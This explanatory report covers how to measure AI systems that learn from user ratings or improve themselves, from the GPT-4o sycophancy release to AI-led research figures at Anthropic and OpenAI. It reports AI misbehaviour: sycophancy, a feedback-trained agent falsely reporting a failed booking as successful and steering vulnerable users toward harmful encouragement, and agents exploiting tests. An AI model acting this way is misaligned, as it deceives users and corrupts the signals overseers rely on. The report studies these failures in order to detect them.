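| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
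| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

An A/B test gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in this test preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Short-term retention therefore wrongly favored HH, as did the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

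The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal: whether people liked the responses. That makes it a weaker audit than it appears, even though some of its users had not supplied the training feedback. If most people have a weakness for flattery, most new users will have it too, just as a second model judge can share the first one's bias.

The test also compared HH with a version that was already too agreeable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the last couple of updates had made the model sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it can't reveal a fault they share.

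The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but their impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

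One correct warning doesn't show that expert impressions reliably predict problems. GPT-4o had received only five major updates in its first year, too few to show how often the testers raise false alarms. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy evaluation is easier to judge, because its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

### How much people reward agreement

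Researchers had linked user approval with agreement well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which responses people preferred. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more honest than a less agreeable one.

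Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, the "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The researchers tested all four on standard questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. About 200 people then discussed policy topics with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on two emails they had written.

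| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy after pressure | Gain in writing quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The four versions scored about the same on an ordinary knowledge test, which may explain why GPT-4o's offline results looked good. On a test with pushback, their scores differed by up to 73 points. In the policy discussions, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, all on five-point scales. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, although a model graded them and the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

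People may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. The study also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline didn't significantly raise its ratings, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small advantage that an A/B test on a large service would detect.

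*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the general preference for agreement is weak. A model grader scored how strongly each response validated the user in three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to capture diverse values.

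Much of that preference was appropriate, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who gives the feedback and what they are asked evidently matter a great deal.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a loop optimises for it. When two HH-RLHF responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time (35.5 out of 60.4). A single choice is little evidence of anyone's taste, but training on millions of them steadily pushes a model toward more agreeable responses.

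### Users who leave and harm that comes later

Average approval also depends on which users stay. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. 700 enjoy its flattery and approve of 90% of its answers, while 300 dislike it and approve of 40%, so average approval is 75%. If half of the dissatisfied group leaves, the average rises to 81%, although no answer has improved. A developer can detect this by tracking all 1,000 original users. If those who left count as not approving, the figure falls from 75% to 69%.

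Some dissatisfied users keep using a chatbot, but for fewer kinds of task. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, describes people who noticed the sycophancy and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. They would still look like satisfied customers in overall retention figures, so it helps to track retention separately for each kind of task.

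High retention doesn't prove quality either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but a developer who treats heavy use as success would still count these users among the best results.

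Harm that appears after a user rates a conversation is harder to measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's value judgments or take over personal decisions. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average, and did the same for conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's judgments or words, and users often expressed regret in these conversations.

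The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. Still, the pattern fits the simple explanation that people can't lower their ratings for harm they haven't noticed.

Several measures can expose what the thumbs miss:

- **Repeated requests.** A user who asks for the same thing again the next day probably didn't get it the first time, whatever they clicked.
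- **Corrected answers.** In conversations where the user disputes an answer, reviewers can establish who was right and count how often the agent abandoned a correct answer. A high count of corrections alone could just mean that the agent gives in easily.
- **Expert review of sampled sessions.** Experts can notice a false belief that pleased the user, especially if they don't see the rating.

The rarer a problem is, the more conversations experts need to review. GPT-4o's flattery was so frequent that reviewers could have found it in a few dozen conversations. Severe distortion of beliefs occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. At a rate of one in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They should add conversations from groups at higher risk, such as very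 long ones about personal matters, and report those results separately.

### Training again and again on thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with the kind of loop that an agent learning from use would follow. A small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved behaviour more likely, and the new version talked to the users again.

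In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and tended to respond badly when the agent mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. A real customer would give a thumbs-up and discover only later, at the airport, that there was no booking. Comparing the agent's claims with the tool's log would reveal the false claim immediately.

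In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a problem would hardly show up in average approval, and the trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into training had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Filtering conversations with a model judge worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

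Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and simulated users who could be manipulated. Their results therefore show what behavior repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce, but not how often that behavior occurs in real products.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first post, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

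OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores for responses to a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, a fall of 64%. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users.

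OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the first result is close to a development score. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from real conversations. But if the same grader produced the reward and both results, its mistakes could make all three look better than they should.

OpenAI now used the A/B test to measure how often each version behaved badly with users, as well as which version they liked. For GPT-5.1, it similarly reported early figures from A/B tests on undesired responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance, which in May had still been a research project outside the release process.

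The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### The case for keeping user feedback

Users also discovered the fault within two days of public use, although the offline tests had looked good. They posted examples, including a chatbot reply describing a café serving soggy cereal as having potential. No fixed test in the release process had included such a question. OpenAI also learned how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not treated as a primary concern.

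User feedback is the only measure in these cases that comes from real use, so it can reveal problems that arose after a benchmark was written. OpenAI still thinks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues' results support this for harm that users recognise, since approval fell where people showed regret.

A thumbs-down is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than a thumbs-up is for deciding what to promote. If the bug-fixing company let its engineers rate each repair, it could read every negative rating and the comment attached, then add the confirmed failures to its tests.

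## AI companies' measures of AI-led research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research their own models carry out. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Such a company resembles a self-improving agent with people in the loop, since each model helps to build the next. But the 26% describes how people and models divide the work, and a company can hand over more work to its models without making faster progress.

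### The R&D Automation Index

The figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese technology site gives the procedure in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents of July 2026.
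2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are categories at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that listed more than sixty tasks in AI R&D and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation. On Anthropic's scale, AL0 means no AI involvement, and the next levels cover AI assistance. The table gives the top three levels as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes them, with an invented example.

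| Level | Meaning | Example: a training run has slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction | An engineer chooses each suspect, and Claude searches the logs and writes the tests |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | An engineer asks Claude to find and fix the slowdown, then reviews the fix |
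| AL5, fully autonomous | AI identifies the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person | Claude notices the slowdown and repairs it |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work at AL5.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks abrupt partly because a task counts as led by AI only once it reaches AL4. If 100 tasks all stood at AL3 in February and 26 of them reached AL4 by August, the share that AI leads would rise from zero to 26%, but the average level would rise only from 3 to 3.26.

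The cut-off also makes extrapolation risky. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that, if the index's present trend continues, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come near full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first 26%, but companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first.

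### Claude as the rater

Claude itself rates how much of the work Claude does. Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Using a separate copy of the model as the grader doesn't remove the risk. In Zhou's self-play experiments, even larger models from the same family shared most of the original judge's bias.

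A grader that is equally generous to AI every month would overstate AI's contribution but not necessarily the trend. The trend would be distorted if the evidence changed, for instance if agents began writing fuller accounts of their contributions while engineers stopped recording theirs.

The task list could distort the trend as well. The tasks come from July 2026, when agents were already doing much of the work. If Anthropic also used this list to rate February, the rating would leave out jobs that people did then and no longer do, and include jobs that exist only because agents made them easy. Using a new list each month would avoid this but make the months harder to compare.

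Anthropic could check the ratings with little work by asking the engineers who did the tasks to rate a random sample of them without seeing Claude's answers. A sample of 300 tasks would give the 26% figure a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as this one.

Even accurate ratings would not measure the quality or importance of the work. Claude can lead a task and do it worse than a person would, or lead many small tasks and none of the important ones.

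### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's older measure is the share of its code that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people.

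The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so Claude did more than take over 80% of the engineers' former work. If total output is 8 times the old amount, up to 20% of it, or 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge, could be code not attributed to Claude. Much of Claude's code may therefore add to the engineers' former output rather than replace it.

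Extra code can be useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

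### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of a small research loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

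The size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains large models, so it has less waste to remove. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code. Even so, a program that is fast in a test can fall short in use, as Srikanth and colleagues found when they put their agents' kernels into real training programs.

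In another experiment, researchers gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

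Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. The suggestion from the best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51% of comparisons, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

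Those moments favoured the models, since the researchers had chosen badly in all of them. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore shows progress from one model to the next, but not that the models have better judgement than researchers. A Claude model judged both sets of comparisons.

### Why the pace rises less than the code

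Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the other three figures because each measures something different. The 26% is a share of tasks, the 80% a share of lines of code, and the 52 a multiple for one small program. The pace of progress depends on the whole process of building a model, including the steps that AI hardly speeds up.

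Anthropic explains the difference with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed:

overall speed-up = 1 / (sum of each part's share of the original time ÷ that part's speed-up)

Suppose the shares in the index were shares of working time. Claude leads 26% of the work and does it 10 times as fast. It collaborates on another 64%, which goes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% doesn't change. The work now takes 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.100 = 0.553 of the original time, an overall speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if the tasks Claude leads took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.9 times. The speeds are invented and a share of tasks is not a share of time, but the example shows how extensive automation can fail to double the overall speed of the work.

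The same rule applies to the training-code test. If a program takes up 10% of a training run's time and Claude makes it 52 times as fast, the whole run becomes about 1.1 times as fast.

Code review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Experiments may also have to wait for computing power, however quickly Claude prepares them.

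Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to infer how much research has sped up from the eightfold rise in code. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the other work limits how much code a company can use. If that other work originally took half the time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise would require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of the time.

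Anthropic's figure therefore suggests that the other work has become faster too, or that engineers now use more code for each useful result. Someone who replied to Kwa described the second possibility, saying their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

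### METR's estimate of the pace

In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of the pace itself, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

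METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the central estimate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval, so METR's figures don't rule out a doubling due to AI.

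The estimate has also risen with newer data. The Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

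In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% faster than that baseline, 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

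METR, an outside reviewer, chose its own analysis but used Anthropic's internal benchmark results. Outside review alone doesn't turn a benchmark into an audit score. If Anthropic's teams also consult those benchmarks when they choose training methods, some of the measured growth may come from selecting methods that score well on them. METR thinks the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

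Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promises that the company will publish its own analysis of the pace.

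Staff estimates are far higher than METR's. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, informal Slack polls put the figure for the newest internal model at around 12 times. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a similar staff survey.

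### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Several of the figures measure how much the companies use AI. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the running time as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

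The number of experiments per active researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so the increase is not due to agents alone. Researchers also posted less in a main channel for asking other teams for technical help. This is indirect but useful evidence, because researchers presumably stop asking when they find answers elsewhere.

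The most informative measure is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. A model groups the tasks by how long a person would need and judges whether the agent succeeded at each one. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

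This is consistent with the claim about a research intern, whose definition includes human direction, but it shows why success alone is a poor measure of autonomy. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which could inflate the success rate if agents fail more often at work that is hard to check.

Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 essay asking where the "intelligence explosion" is, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The overall success rate can stay flat while success rises within each range of task lengths, if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose agents first receive 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and succeed at 80% and 30% of them. Later they receive 50 of each and succeed at 90% and 50%. The overall success rate is 70% both times. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate longer tasks more often, so a single average could miss real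 progress. The number of delegated tasks could also rise without agents getting better.

### Pull requests, releases and downloads

Two studies of software developers follow extra coding activity further towards its results. In one, He and colleagues (July 2026) tracked 802 developers whose pull requests, or proposed changes to a codebase, reached 2.09 times their baseline. The share that reviewers merged and the share that developers later reverted both stayed flat.

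The result counts against the simplest objection, that AI just produces more changes for reviewers to reject. Someone who used to propose ten changes a month and have eight merged would now propose about 21 and have about 17 merged. But with a constant revert rate, the number of reverted changes also doubles. A merge shows only that a reviewer accepted a change, so the figures don't show whether the project needed twice as many.

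Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the 180% increase, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3). Smaller increases in activity would give a lower ratio.

Amdahl's law offers one explanation, because a release also needs design, testing and decisions, which faster coding doesn't speed up. Downloads also depend on demand, and people don't install twice as many programs just because developers write them faster. Download counts can also miss benefits, such as a fix for existing users. Even so, the study shows that a large rise in activity can reveal little about the final result.

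### From activity to outcome

These measures form a rough sequence. Activity is the work agents do, output is what that work produces, and an outcome is a change in what the developer wanted to improve.

| Type | Measure | Reported result | Who measured it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI, about itself | Whether the agents achieved anything |
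| Activity | Tasks that AI leads | 26% | Anthropic, about itself, with Claude as rater | How fast and how well Claude does them |
| Activity | Merged code written by AI | Over 80% | Anthropic, about itself | Whether the code was needed |
| Output | Merged code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic, about itself | The value of each line |
| Output | Speed-up of fixed training code | From about 3 to about 52 times | Anthropic, about itself | Whether real training gets faster |
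| Output | Pull requests | 2.09 times baseline | He and colleagues | Whether the software is better |
| Output | Software releases | Up 30% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Whether anyone uses them |
| Outcome | Downloads | No matching rise | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Benefits to existing users |
| Outcome | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data | How much AI contributed, and progress on other work |

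The activity measures can serve as early warnings. A company's agents have to start doing research before they can speed it up, so a jump in the share of AI-led tasks is a good reason to look for acceleration, though it can't show how much there is. Output measures come closer to showing that, particularly when the task stays the same from one model to the next, but the company has to check whether the extra output removes a bottleneck or just moves it to the reviewers.

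Even a faster pace of progress doesn't show that each model is better at making improvements than the last. Anthropic's staff, methods and computing power changed along with its models, so separating their effects would take something like a swap test for a whole research programme. That would be extremely expensive, but a company could run a smaller trial by randomly assigning comparable research projects to teams using either the newest model or the previous one, with equal time and computing power. It could then count how many of each group's improvements still help when engineers add them to the next full training run.

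## A dashboard for a self-improving agent

A trial with whole research teams would be far too expensive for the bug-fixing company, which needs measures it can take every night or every month. Ordinary advice on monitoring agents is a reasonable start. *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends measuring an agent's reliability, output quality, cost per task and value to the business. Teams observe the agent for two to four weeks to establish baselines, then set warning and critical levels for alerts.

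A company whose agent rewrites itself has to adapt this advice. The guidance doesn't separate scores used to guide changes from scores used to check them. AWS also suggests letting software adjust the baselines as the agent matures. If audited quality falls by half a point a week, the baseline may fall with it, and nobody will get an alert. The company should keep its original agent, version 0, as a fixed baseline.

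### Ten measures

In these formulas, D is the development score and A is the audit score. D₀ and A₀ are the scores for version 0, and Dₜ and Aₜ are the scores for the version after round t.

| Measure | Formula | When to take it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development score (D) | Development tasks solved / attempted | For every candidate | Computing |
| Audit score (A) | Audit tasks solved / attempted | On a schedule fixed in advance, here after every round | Computing, and wear on the audit set |
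| Optimism gap | (Dₜ − D₀) − (Aₜ − A₀) | At every audit | Nothing extra |
| Transfer ratio | Gain on held-out or new tasks / (Dₜ − D₀) | At every audit, and before the agent takes on a new kind of work | A test set for each kind of work |
| Grader's agreement with a reference | Share of good outputs accepted, and share of bad outputs accepted | Monthly, and after a marked change in the agent's output | Experts' time |
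| Reward-hacking rate | Runs with a confirmed exploit / runs inspected | At every promotion, on a random sample | Reviewers' time |
| Regressions | Tasks the old version solved and the new one fails / tasks the old version solved | At every promotion | Storage of results for each task |
| Cost per audited point | Total spending since version 0 / (Aₜ − A₀) | At every audit | Bookkeeping |
| Human repairs per accepted change | Repairs that people make to the system / promotions | Monthly, from a running log | Discipline in keeping the log |
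| Outcome in use | For example, repairs reopened within three months / repairs shipped | Monthly | A delay of three months |

Nine of the ten can serve as leading indicators, though of different things.

| Measure | Warning sign | Leading indicator of |
|---|---|---|
| Development score | A sudden jump | The audit score, mainly early in a run |
| Audit score | No gain while the development score rises | The outcome in use |
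| Optimism gap | Steady widening | Disappointing results after release |
| Transfer ratio | A fall from one audit to the next | Failure on work that the loop has not practised |
| Grader's agreement | The grader accepts more bad outputs | False gains in any score from that grader |
| Reward-hacking rate | Any clear rise | A development score that overstates quality |
| Regressions | Losses concentrated in one kind of task | Complaints from the users who need that kind |
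| Cost per audited point | A steep rise | The round after which further work isn't worth its price |
| Human repairs | No decline as the run goes on | A stall once people stop helping |
| Outcome in use | More reopened repairs | Nothing, because it is the lagging result itself |

The company should check these relationships against its own records before relying on them.

A regression count needs a baseline, because an agent may solve a task one night and fail it the next with no change to its code. Running the same version twice shows how many results flip by chance. If 8% of solved tasks fail on the second run, a 9% regression rate after a promotion is no cause for alarm.

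The spending figure should include everything the loop used. Chen and colleagues count evaluator calls, data, failed candidates and human work in the end-to-end cost, which determines whether a loop is worth running.

Human repairs matter because they can produce gains that look like the agent's own. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), only people could change the part of the system that judged each step and kept the records. One of their early repairs made the evaluator report cases where no camera could see the target. The agent then requested a model for choosing better viewpoints, found a bug in the planner it received and built a skill for looking around. Someone who saw only a list of accepted changes would credit that skill to the loop alone, but with a dated log of repairs they could see what prompted it.

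### Five invented rounds

The following numbers are invented. The company runs five rounds. After each round, it audits the current version on the same 500 tasks, which it does not use to choose changes.

| Round | Development score | Audit score | Optimism gap (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 48% | 46% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 61% | 51% | 10 | 0.52 |
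| 4 | 66% | 50% | 16 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 70% | 49% | 21 | 0.30 |

By round 5 the development score has gained 30 points and the audit score 9, so the gap is 21 points. With 500 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error of one audit score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points

Every version attempts the same 500 tasks, so some of the error in the difference between two scores cancels. If two versions get different results on a share d of the tasks and their scores differ by Δ, the standard error of that difference is √((d − Δ²) / 500). If d is 10%, this is about 1.4 points for the later rounds, compared with about 3.2 points if each audit used a different set of 500 tasks.

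The agent has almost certainly improved since version 0, because its 9-point gain is nearly three standard errors even without the benefit of shared tasks.

The data also support the claim that audited gains have stopped. The audit score rose 5 points a round over the first two rounds, a pace that would have added another 15 by round 5. Instead, it fell 1 point over the next three rounds, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.8. A true gain of a point or so is still possible, but that is far less than the 15 points the development score added over the same rounds.

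The audit scores don't support the claim that quality is falling. Between rounds 3 and 5 the score dropped from 51% to 49%, or from 255 solved tasks to 245. If the two versions differ on 50 tasks, the later one solved 20 of them and the earlier one solved the other 30. Fifty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time. Round 3 also stands out only because its score is the highest of the six, and scores picked out for being high tend to be lucky. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average audit score over rounds 2 to 5 is exactly 50%, which is consistent with an agent whose quality has stopped changing.

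An audit would need about 2,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 2 points, again assuming the versions differ on 10% of tasks.

The cost per point shows the same pattern. Suppose each round costs $3,000, including $1,000 for the audit. The first two rounds cost $600 per audited point. The next three cost $9,000 in total and brought no measurable gain, which raised the cost over the whole run to $1,667 per audited point. If the company had tracked development points instead, it would have seen the cost rise only from $400 per point in the first two rounds to $600 in the last three, and it might well have paid for a sixth round.

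This pattern occurs in practice. In a study of video understanding, Chen and colleagues describe a baseline method whose validation accuracy kept rising over the rounds while its accuracy on held-out questions did not.

### Pause, inspect or roll back

The company should write its decision rules before the run, while nobody has a favourite version to defend. The rules below are one workable set. In them, "clearly" means the 95% interval excludes zero.

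| Action | Rule | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The audit score has clearly risen over the last three rounds | No, because the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8 |
| Pause promotions and inspect | No clear rise over three rounds, while the optimism gap has widened by more than 5 points | Yes, because the gap has widened from 5 points to 21 |
| Roll back | The audit score has clearly fallen, or inspection finds an exploit or regression the company can't accept | Not on this evidence |

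The 5-point limit is a judgement, but it is more than three times the audit's 1.4-point error. The three-round window is a compromise. A two-round window would have triggered the pause one round earlier and saved $3,000, but would also stop more runs that were still improving. If the true gain were 1 point a round, the three-round test would fail to show a clear rise 43% of the time and the two-round test 70% of the time. A pause costs little and is easy to reverse, so the company can tolerate some false alarms.

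Inspection should begin with the development tasks that the agent has learned to solve since round 2. Engineers could read 30 of those solutions, chosen at random:

- If some exploit the tests, the company repairs the tests and returns to the last version without the exploit.
- If the code handles only the particular inputs in the tests, the agent has overfit, and the loop needs new development tasks.
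- If the solutions are sound, the audit deserves a closer look. Its grader may reject correct work, or its tasks may call for skills that the development tasks don't exercise.

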